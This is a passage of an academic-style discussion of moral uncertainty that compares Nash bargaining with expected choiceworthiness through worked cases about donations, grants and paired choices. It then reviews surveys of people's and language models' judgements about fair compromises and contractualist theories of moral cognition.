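The firefighting robot could enter only one room, but a donor unsure which moral view is right can divide money between causes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use such a donor, James, to compare Nash bargaining with maximising expected choiceworthiness. James can spend his budget on fighting poverty or on animal welfare. On the poverty view, animal suffering counts for little, so the money does far more good against poverty, while on the animal view it does far more good when spent on animal welfare. James knows what his money would achieve for each cause, so his only uncertainty is moral.

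### Splitting the money or tossing for it

Suppose James has £10,000, 60% credence in the poverty view and 40% in the animal view. On each view, every pound given to the favoured cause adds the same value, and a pound given to the other cause adds none. As with Jane's fortune in Torn Up, maximising expected choiceworthiness then means giving everything to one cause. James should give it all to animals if the stakes on the animal view are more than one and a half times those on the poverty view, and all to poverty relief if they are less than that. If they are exactly one and a half times as high, every division has the same expected choiceworthiness.

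Many people in James's position feel strongly inclined to split the money. Nash bargaining seems to explain why, since it gives £6,000 to poverty relief and £4,000 to animals when the disagreement point is each view's worst outcome.

However, the Nash product depends only on an option's expected value on each view. The split is worth 60% of the maximum on the poverty view and 40% on the animal view. James could instead toss a weighted coin that sends the whole £10,000 to poverty relief with probability 0.6 and to animals otherwise. He could also give £3,000 to poverty relief and £2,000 to animals, then toss the same coin for the remaining £5,000. All three options have the same expected values, so they have the same Nash product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If they are right, Nash bargaining doesn't capture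 what attracts people to splitting.

They consider the defence that if 10,000 donors like James each tossed the coin, the share of the money going to poverty relief would almost certainly be within two percentage points of 60%, much as if the donors had each split their donation. They reply that this defence uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They think we should first work out how one person ought to respond to her uncertainty, then ask which procedures work well when many people adopt them.

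Expected choiceworthiness can also recommend a split if returns diminish. For example, if the stakes are equal and the value of a donation on each view is the square root of the favoured cause's share, James should give about 69% to poverty relief. If value instead rises with the logarithm of the amount, he should give exactly 60%, because the formula for expected choiceworthiness is then the logarithm of the weighted Nash product. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard such a match between the two methods as a coincidence. In their own examples they assume constant returns, since one donor's gift is small next to what the world already spends on a cause. That assumption suits James better than a foundation with billions, which could use up a charity's best opportunities.

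Diminishing returns also remove the tie between the split and the coin. With square-root returns, the 60/40 split is worth about 0.77 on the poverty view and 0.63 on the animal view, while the coin is worth only 0.6 and 0.4. So the tie arises only when returns are constant, but that is also when James most needs bargaining to justify a split.

Greaves adds that people also want to split when they are unsure about facts. Suppose James is certain of the poverty view but doesn't know which of two poverty charities is more effective. Because only one moral view is involved, the Nash solution is to give everything to the charity with the higher expected value, yet many donors would still want to split. A defender of bargaining could dismiss that desire, along with the dislike of the coin, as a mistake about probability. But if our intuitions about splitting are so unreliable, they give bargaining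 little support in the moral case either.

### Caution about morality but not about facts

Nash bargaining ties the split and the coin because it averages each view's values over the possible facts before taking the logarithms that make it favour balance. Unequal results across views therefore lower the total, while variation across possible facts makes no difference if each view's average stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as aversion to moral risk and illustrate it with two acts, *a* and *b*. In their example, James has equal credence in two views, X and Y, whose units are comparable, and thinks rain and sun equally likely.

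| | View X, rain | View X, sun | View Y, rain | View Y, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act *a* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Act *b* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. On either view, *a* has an expected value of 1.5, while *b* has an expected value of 2 on View X and 1 on View Y. If we measure gains from zero, the weighted Nash product is 1.5^0.5 × 1.5^0.5 = 1.5 for *a* and 2^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 1.41, for *b*. (The 2019 draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.)

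Act *a* is balanced between the two views only until James sees the weather, although choosing it seems a sensible way to avoid favouring either. Whether it rains or not, *a* is worth 2 on one view and 1 on the other, just like *b*, so the two acts would have the same product if he knew the weather in advance.

We can turn this into a reversal by making *a* worth 5% less in every case and ruling out lotteries. Before James knows the weather, the product is 1.425 for *a*, still slightly more than for *b*, so he should choose *a*. If he knew that it would rain, or knew that it would be sunny, the product for *a* would be only about 1.34, and he should choose *b*. James would therefore choose *a* while knowing that any reliable forecast would make him switch. Under expected choiceworthiness he would choose *b* throughout.

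Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that this kind of caution doesn't favour safe acts. An act that might turn out extremely well or extremely badly on every view can have the same Nash product as one with a certain, moderate result. This objection is weaker than it sounds, and less serious than the reversal, because each view's numbers come from its own ranking of gambles. If a view considered the gamble too dangerous, its numbers would already reflect that.

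### The independence axiom

Nash bargaining violates the independence axiom from Harsanyi's theorem, under which mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with James's donation. Suppose his credences are equal. Giving everything to poverty relief has a product of zero because it is worth nothing on the animal view, and giving everything to animals has a product of zero because it is worth nothing on the poverty view, so the two options tie. If each is then mixed half and half with poverty relief, the first option is unchanged and its product is still zero, but the second becomes a fair coin toss between the two causes, with a product of 0.5. The mixtures no longer tie.

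They do not count this as an objection in itself, since any rule that differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break at least one of the axioms. The breach does refute a suspicion Greaves raises, that Nash bargaining might be expected choiceworthiness with a clever method of rescaling, because no rescaling would rank the coin toss above both of its possible results.

Peitler takes the breach more seriously, because an average of two results can't be higher than both. In his example, an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, and the Nash solution is a coin toss.

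Peitler argues that the toss attracts us for reasons outside the bargaining problem. People may care about procedure, so that someone who loses a public toss feels better than someone whom the arbitrator passes over. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. To set the first reason aside, Peitler asks us to imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Much of the attraction then seems to disappear. A public draw could still be useful to the charitable foundation, because members who lost might accept the result more readily. This reason doesn't apply to the undecided trustee, who is choosing between moral hypotheses, not people.

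Peitler proposes another solution, which scales each party's gains so that the disagreement point is 0 and the party's best result is 1, then adds them. No lottery can score higher than the best single option under this rule. In the grant case, with gains measured from the worst outcomes and equal weights, nurse training scores 1.125 and each of its rivals scores 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the sums match those we found by equalising ranges, so the shelter wins narrowly. Someone who likes bargaining because it needs no exchange rate, but who rejects lotteries, could therefore end up with a version of expected choiceworthiness.

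### Two choices at once

In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian view and a common-sense view. Each cell below lists the combination's value on the utilitarian view, then its value on the common-sense view.

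| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian view, killing one is only 1 better than letting two die, but funding extinction-risk work is 19 better than supporting homeless people. On the common-sense view, letting two die is 19 better and supporting homeless people is 1 better.

If Jenny takes the choices separately, each has only two options, and the views disagree about both. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss for each choice. Every cell in the table has a probability of one quarter, so the two tosses together have an expected value of 0 on both views. She might end up killing one person and supporting homeless people, which is worth −9 on both.

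If Jenny takes the choices together, she has four options. The worst outcome on the Pareto frontier is −10 on each view, so letting two die and funding extinction-risk work gains 19 on both. This option is the Nash solution, and it needs no coin toss. Greaves reaches the same result from the random dictator point, worth 0 on both views. Jenny moves from (0, 0) to (9, 9) simply by considering both choices at once.

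The larger framing lets stakes matter without requiring us to compare them between moral views. We can't say whether the killing matters more on the common-sense view than on the utilitarian view, but we can say that on the common-sense view it matters 19 times as much as the donation. Each choice then tends to follow the view on which it matters more relative to the other choice. Jenny can't make this comparison when she considers the killing by itself.

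With a fixed exchange rate, expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether Jenny considers the two choices separately or together, because their values add up. If one unit on the common-sense view is worth *k* units on the utilitarian view, she should let two die if *k* is above 1/19 and fund extinction-risk work if *k* is below 19. The framing would matter if the choices interacted, for instance if the killing affected how much good the donation did.

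### Which choices belong together?

The framing can also determine who gets a grant. Suppose the foundation must also choose a caterer, and View 1 favours the local firm by 0.1 while View 2 favours the charitable one by 40. If the foundation bargains over the two decisions separately, it funds nurse training and gives the local firm a 60% chance of the contract, a combination worth about 7.1 on View 1 and 33 on View 2. If it bargains over both together, the Nash solution is the night shelter and the charitable caterer, worth 10 on View 1 and 40 on View 2.

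The joint result is better on both views. In effect, the View 2 members give way on the grant in return for getting their way on the caterer. But the nurses lose their money because the foundation is also planning a dinner. If the foundation had made the grant in March and considered the dinner in April, the nurses would have kept the money.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on framing a serious problem. The most fundamental framing would include every decision Jenny might ever face, which is too much for anyone to work with. A usable theory must therefore give much the same answers when applied to smaller parts of a life. Since no way of dividing a life into parts is special, the answers should also agree across many different divisions. The answers from Nash bargaining don't agree in this way, and any framing short of the largest looks arbitrary.

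Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options should be the plans she is able to decide on at the time, because a theory of moral uncertainty is for people who are trying to decide what to do. They call this decisionism. Hardly anyone can settle on a complete plan for the rest of her life, except perhaps someone about to die, so the largest framing is almost never the right one. But Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as a single choice and take the compromise. Without decisionism, when their theory replaces lotteries with the most probable option, it would let Jenny choose any cell in the table, including the one worth −9 on both views, because a tie permits either option.

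Decisionism gives a good answer in Jenny's case, but it makes the right choice depend on a person's ability to plan. Two donors with the same credences and opportunities might have to give to different charities because one can keep more decisions in mind. The limits of that ability are also vague. The foundation's trustees can certainly decide on a grant and a caterer together, and with some effort they could include next year's grant, which might change the result again. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave for later work a precise account of what someone is able to decide.

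They also point out in a note that expected choiceworthiness has its own framing problem when it relies on rescaling. Jenny's case shows this if her credence in the common-sense view is raised to 60%. When she takes the choices separately and equalises ranges, every gap becomes 1, so she follows the common-sense view both times and supports homeless people. When she takes them together, both views already have a range of 20. Letting two die and funding extinction-risk work then scores 9, against 2 for letting two die and supporting homeless people, so she funds extinction-risk work. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem only if the exchange rate between the views comes from outside the decision, either from a true comparison between them or from rescaling once over all possible options.

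### An application that nobody would fund

A framing can also be too large, by including options that no one would take seriously. Abdullah, the grant-maker who received a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals, has equal credence in two versions of utilitarianism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give his four applications these values:

| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
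| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rats, equalising ranges gives scores of 0.5 for the cash transfers, 0.5 for the leaflets and 0.7 for the disease project, so the disease project wins. Including the rats stretches the range on the all-animals view to 70, which shrinks the disease project's lead over the cash transfers on that view from 0.5 to about 0.07. The cash transfers then win by about 0.93 to 0.91. Equalising variance produces the same switch.

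The Nash solution switches too if the disagreement point combines the worst results from all the applications. Without the rats, that point is (10, 0). The disease project gains 5 and 9, for a product of 45, while the cash transfers and the leaflets each gain nothing on one view. With the rats, the point moves to (−50, 0). The cash transfers now gain 60 and 10, for a product of 600, and the disease project gains 65 and 9, for a product of 585. (With equal weights, we can leave out the exponents.)

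If we take the disagreement point or the ranges from the Pareto frontier alone, the disease project wins again, but this remedy is fragile because a tiny improvement in a proposal that still has no chance of winning can change the result. Suppose the experiments were worth 10.1 on the humans-only view instead of 0, just above the cash transfers. They would then be on the frontier, even though they would still be terrible on the all-animals view. The disagreement point would move to (−50, 0), the range on the all-animals view would again be 70, and both methods would select the cash transfers instead of the disease project.

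Rescaling over all possible options, instead of the four applications, would stop a single proposal from having this effect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that some of the difficulty would remain, because the winner shouldn't depend on whether the set of all possible options includes dominated ones, but it still could. A true exchange rate removes this difficulty. If the two columns are already comparable, the disease project has an expected choiceworthiness of 12 and the cash transfers 10, whatever other proposals Abdullah receives.

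### How the verdict changed

In her lecture slides, Greaves judged Nash bargaining to be, if anything, slightly inferior to expected choiceworthiness. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness because of bargaining's treatment of lotteries and its dependence on framing. They were unsure whether bargaining's greater resistance to fanaticism was a merit, but they thought that anyone who disagreed with their preference would do best to appeal to fanaticism.

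Plant tentatively came to the opposite conclusion in 2022. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt kept the draft's preference in the abstract of a 2023 working paper, but in their published 2024 article they call it an open question which approach is better. They explain that bargaining behaves in many of the ways its supporters hoped, but so does expected choiceworthiness with rescaling.

They kept their objections. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the published article still raises the worry about randomising and still says that choosing any framing other than the largest seems arbitrary. It concludes that bargaining is not obviously superior but "neither is it clearly inferior". The change therefore seems to be in how much weight they give the objections.

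The more cautious verdict is easier to defend. Jenny's case shows that framing also affects expected choiceworthiness when she rescales over the options at hand, whereas the draft treated it as a problem for bargaining alone. The remaining objection is to lotteries, which Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid by choosing the most probable option, although stakes then have no influence on an isolated choice between two options. Both objections, to framing and to lotteries, still fully apply when bargaining is compared with expected choiceworthiness that uses a true exchange rate. With such a rate, Jenny could take her choices in any order, Abdullah could ignore the rats, and James would never need to flip a coin. But James would have to know how much a pound for animals is worth on one view compared with a pound for poverty relief on the other, and bargaining was attractive mainly because it let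 him decide without knowing this.

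## What people judge to be a fair compromise

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were guessing about other people when they doubted that donors who split their money would be just as happy to toss a coin for it. Much of the argument over the rules relies on such guesses, often backed by one philosopher's reaction to one invented case. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) instead used computer-generated cases and asked hundreds of people which compromise was best.

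### Three proposals for a health department

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the case, the benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or a longer life. Moore and colleagues wanted cases where adding up the groups' benefits and multiplying them would select different proposals. In one case about the cost of a visit, two of the proposals saved each group these amounts in dollars:

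| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The remaining proposal was no better than the equal one for any group. The sum here is the expected choiceworthiness formula with group sizes as weights, and the product is the Nash product with gains measured from zero. The groups are the same size, so we can leave the weights out.

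In the main set of 19,657 cases, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and the two rules selected different proposals in 162 cases, or 0.8%. In a second set, benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101, and the rules selected different proposals about 17% of the time. From each set, Moore and colleagues randomly drew 18 cases where the selections differed and 16 where they matched.

Nine numbers are hard to take in at once, so some participants also saw charts. In a bar chart, the total area of a proposal's bars represented its sum. In a three-dimensional chart, each proposal was a box with one side for each group's benefit, so its volume represented the product. Participants could turn the boxes around on the screen. Moore and colleagues recruited Americans through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and first tested whether they could read the charts. Only 646 of 3,239 passed. In each of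 the four chart conditions, 102 people judged four cases each. The results for the main set were:

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose neither | Chose the shared proposal when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Boxes | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

People favored the product by a wide margin in every condition, and the second set of cases showed the same trend. Moore and colleagues were surprised that even the bar chart, which they had designed to illustrate the sum, strengthened the preference for the product. But a bar of height 1 beside two of height 101 also makes the neglected group easy to notice, so the chart may have drawn more attention to inequality than to total area. Without charts, many people were probably guessing, since only 42%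 picked the proposal the rules agreed on, when a third would have done so by chance.

### Other reasons to choose the equal proposal

When each group's benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product favor different proposals only if one proposal gives the groups 101, 101 and 1 and the other gives each group 51. So in the main set, the proposal with the higher product was always the equal split. Someone who cared only about equality, or only about the worst-off group, would have made the same choice.

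A utilitarian might also favour the equal proposal, because a second $50 off a medical bill may well matter less than the first. If the value of a saving grows with its square root, the equal proposal has a total value of about 21.4 and the unequal one about 21.1. Maximising the product of benefits is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, so the experiment can't distinguish people who reject adding up benefits from people who add them up but think each additional dollar matters less.

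Moore and colleagues compared the product with two other rules, one of which was a sum with a penalty for gaps between groups. When the penalty had 20% or 30% of the weight, this rule selected the same proposal as the product in every case they analysed. At other settings, participants preferred the product's proposals where the two rules selected different ones. The results therefore support a moderate penalty for inequality as much as they support the product.

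Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product over the other rule, maximin. In the main set, maximin never ranks a proposal strictly above one with a higher product, because any proposal that gives everyone at least 51 has a higher product than any that leaves a group with 1. The evidence against maximin must therefore come from the second set. It fits with earlier experiments by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and his co-authors, in which people preferred the highest total to the highest minimum. Most people's judgements seem to fall somewhere between maximising the sum and maximising the minimum, but the product is only one of many rules that do.

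The wording of the question may also have favoured the product, because participants had to choose the "best compromise", and a proposal that gives one group almost nothing doesn't sound much like a compromise. They might have answered differently if Moore and colleagues had asked what the health department should do.

The experiment's main limitation for the charitable foundation is that the groups had conflicting interests, not conflicting moral views. Everyone's benefit was in dollars, days, minutes or years, so nobody had to compare a unit of value on one moral view with a unit on another. The main attraction of Nash bargaining is that it avoids that comparison, and the experiment didn't test this advantage. It also didn't offer lotteries, so we still don't know what most donors would think of flipping a coin.

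Moore and colleagues also searched existing collections of moral judgements for cases where the sum and the product give different answers. In the Moral Machine survey, about whom a self-driving car should save, the answers differed in 0.7% of the comparisons. In Value Kaleidoscope, where a language model lists the values for and against an action, they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%, although the published table prints 15%. In one of these cases, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name to patch up their relationship. He should send them according to the product, but not according to the sum. Moore and colleagues treat these figures as rough because they depend heavily on how one turns judgements into numbers.

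### How language models chose

Moore and colleagues gave the same kinds of cases to five language models, replacing the charts with written calculations. In the main set, when the product and the sum favored different proposals, GPT-4 chose the product's proposal 83% to 93% of the time, depending on which calculations it received, and never chose the sum's proposal. But when both rules favored the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it only 40% to 65% of the time. It could usually identify the proposal with the largest area or volume when asked directly, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

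Moore and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 only partly matches human judgements. The match is closest between people who saw no charts, who chose the shared proposal 42% of the time, and GPT-4 without calculations, which chose it 40% of the time. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so we can infer little from these results about how current models would choose.

### An outcome that most people called immoral

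A more recent result seems to contradict these findings. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* (2026), Malter and Metcalfe asked people about the morality of two scenarios with "rational" outcomes. Over 80% considered the "Nash Pareto-optimal outcome" immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other.

How much this conflicts with Moore and colleagues' results depends on which of Nash's ideas Malter and Metcalfe tested. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and it can differ greatly from the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose two people each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other person gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. If that is also what happens without a deal, the bargaining solution is for both to cooperate. So calling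 mutual defection immoral is not an objection to the bargaining solution.

Malter and Metcalfe's abstract mentions both bargaining solutions and equilibria. The words "Pareto-optimal" rule out outcomes like mutual defection, which is worse for both people than cooperating, but not every equilibrium. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players get 10 and 9 if both choose A, 1 and 11 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both A and B are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but the product of gains is 90 for A and 11 for B. If people condemned B as unfair to the first player, their judgment would match the bargaining solution.

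Even if Malter and Metcalfe did test the bargaining solution, both sets of results could be right. People can pick a proposal as the best of three without thinking it moral. The health department's groups also started from equal positions, while the Nash solution can favour a party that has less to lose if the talks fail.

### When a stronger position seems to deserve more

Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree on a split. If they don't, one gets £40 from somewhere else and the other gets nothing. The Nash solution gives £70 to the person with the £40 alternative and £30 to the other, so each gets £30 more than they would without a deal. Whether this seems fair may depend on how they came to be sharing the money.

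Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people outside a negotiation which split of a fixed amount was morally best. In one study, the two parties were negotiating over a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in another, they could trade with someone else. In both studies, people overwhelmingly favoured the party in the stronger position, and classic models of bargaining precisely predicted their judgements. When the money was a donation, people instead favoured equality or redistribution.

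Moral judgements about a split therefore depend on more than what each party would gain, which makes it hard to say which judgements should guide the foundation. Its members resemble negotiators if they can resign and take their money elsewhere, but they are deciding how to give money away. If last year's grant to the youth club is the default, View 1's supporters have a stronger position and the Nash solution moves towards the shelter. People who think of the members as negotiators might accept that, while those who think of them as donors might see no reason for last year's grant to matter.

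### Morality as imagined bargaining

Several of these studies are based on resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is a family of moral theories on which right and wrong depend on what people would agree to. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that human moral judgement approximates the agreements that rational bargainers would reach. "Resource-rational" means that this approximation saves time and effort.

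Real negotiation is too slow for most decisions, so people use two kinds of shortcut. They can imagine a negotiation instead of holding one, and they can settle on a general standard instead of making a new deal each time. On this theory, adding up everyone's welfare and following rules such as "don't lie" can both be quick ways to approximate an agreement. Evidence that people sometimes add up welfare therefore doesn't refute the theory. Testing it requires predictions about when people will use each shortcut.

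*When rules are over-ruled* describes experiments on imagined negotiation. In one story, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to alter his neighbour's property, for instance by painting the house blue. Hank would normally need the neighbour's permission. People who judge by imagining a bargain should ask whether the neighbour would have agreed, which depends on how much the change would harm the neighbour and what there is to gain. The experimenters conclude that people sometimes do judge rule-breaking in this way, and that neither fixed rules nor consequences alone can explain the pattern. The experiments are evidence that people consider what others would agree to, but they don't show which formula, if any, describes the agreements people imagine.

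Levine and colleagues use ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another, to show how an agreement can differ from the split with the highest total benefit. The total is highest if the second person gets every token, but the first has no reason to agree to that. The Nash solution gives them five tokens each, worth $5 and $10. This example would make a better test than the health department's equal proposal, because someone who wanted both people to receive the same amount of money would give the first about 6.7 tokens. It still wouldn't distinguish people who maximize the Nash product from people who prefer to hand out equal numbers of tokens.

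Contractualism also doesn't necessarily lead to the Nash product. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews the main versions. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and argued for maximin. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend maximising average utility. David Gauthier originally proposed minimising the largest concession anyone makes, relative to what they could have hoped for, which for two parties gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and gives no formula. A preference for the product over the sum therefore supports contractualism only indirectly.

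Moore and colleagues chose the product partly because other models of agreement were harder to work with. They tried to turn Newberry and Ord's parliament into a game in which groups take turns to vote and each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. Suppose two small groups have different favourites but share a second choice. Both might be better off if they both voted for the second choice. But each group's vote moves a fixed share of the probability, so each does better to vote for its own favourite, whatever the other does, and the compromise gets no votes. Newberry and Ord's delegates can reach the compromise only if they can make deals and keep them.

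### Those with nothing to bargain with

Several of the 27 commentaries on Levine and colleagues' theory, published in the same journal, question the role of bargaining power. Mullen and Bauman (2026) argue in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* that a full theory must address whether the existing distribution of power is just, as well as what people would agree to given that power. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar think that strategic self-interest can't explain moral judgements between unequal parties without separate principles of fairness. *Altruism and normative bargaining* (2026) suggests that explaining altruism may require bargaining under ideal conditions instead of actual ones.

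Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people believe those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. Lloyd, who proposed giving each moral view its own share of resources, adds in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble explaining common judgements about animals and people not yet born. He also thinks its defenders underestimate how much rival theories can explain. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare the theory with expected choiceworthiness.

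Bargaining between moral views avoids part of this problem. Chickens can't negotiate, but a view on which they matter can be represented in the bargaining with a weight of 0.4. The children who would sleep under the foundation's bed nets have no vote, but their welfare counts fully under View 2. The children are still at a disadvantage if few members hold View 2 or if the disagreement point favours View 1.

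Mullen and Bauman also doubt that people can imagine negotiations accurately. Negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it, even after talking. A View 1 supporter who tries to imagine a fair deal with View 2 may therefore imagine one that View 2's supporters would reject.

### From acceptance to rightness

Even a perfect experiment would show only which rule people accept. Le Pargneux distinguishes theories of how people judge from theories of what they ought to do, and draws on the second kind for ideas about the first. Inferring what is right from what people accept requires a further premise.

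One possible premise is that moral intuitions are evidence. Philosophers treat their own intuitions this way when they reject My Favourite Theory because of a case about a doctor and a chimpanzee. Moore and colleagues' method improves on theirs by sampling cases at random, which protects against picking only examples that suit one's favourite rule. But people may share the same mistakes, and Robinson's warning about folk physics applies to a survey about fairness too. The preference for the product also rose from 54% to 76% when people saw a bar chart, so anyone who counts these answers as evidence has to decide which presentation helps people see what matters.

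Participants also chose among outcomes rather than rules, so preferring $51 for everyone in one case doesn't commit anyone to the Nash product in general. Someone who likes that result might dislike the rule after learning that a better set of applications can leave View 2 worse off, or that planning a dinner can make the nurses lose their grant. They might also dislike the sum after reading the firefighting robot example. A survey about rules would have to explain these consequences first.

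Another possible premise is that agreement itself makes a rule right, or at least legitimate. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would form. They mean what people with different interests would endorse under the right conditions, which may differ from what those people accept now. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, would centre the approach on impartial deliberation. Both proposals make actual acceptance less important, because someone must first decide which conditions are right or what counts as impartial, and no one can settle that with a survey without assuming an answer.

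Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, point out that theories that try to derive the conditions from self-interest alone struggle to find principles that are both uniquely rational and morally compelling. The axioms of the Nash solution, for example, single out one agreement, but they don't make it fair if one party starts out desperate.

Acceptance matters more directly when the people who accept a rule must live with it. Mullen and Bauman cite research showing that people who think a procedure was fair often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject. The foundation could ask its members to choose a rule before they know which applicants will apply. If nearly all of them chose the Nash product, that would be a good reason to use it, even if some other rule were better in theory. If they split 54 to 17, with the rest undecided, the foundation would need another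 rule for combining their opinions about rules. The trustee's two hypotheses can't consent to a rule, so a survey is useful to her only as evidence, and only if she has reason to trust other people's judgement about moral uncertainty.
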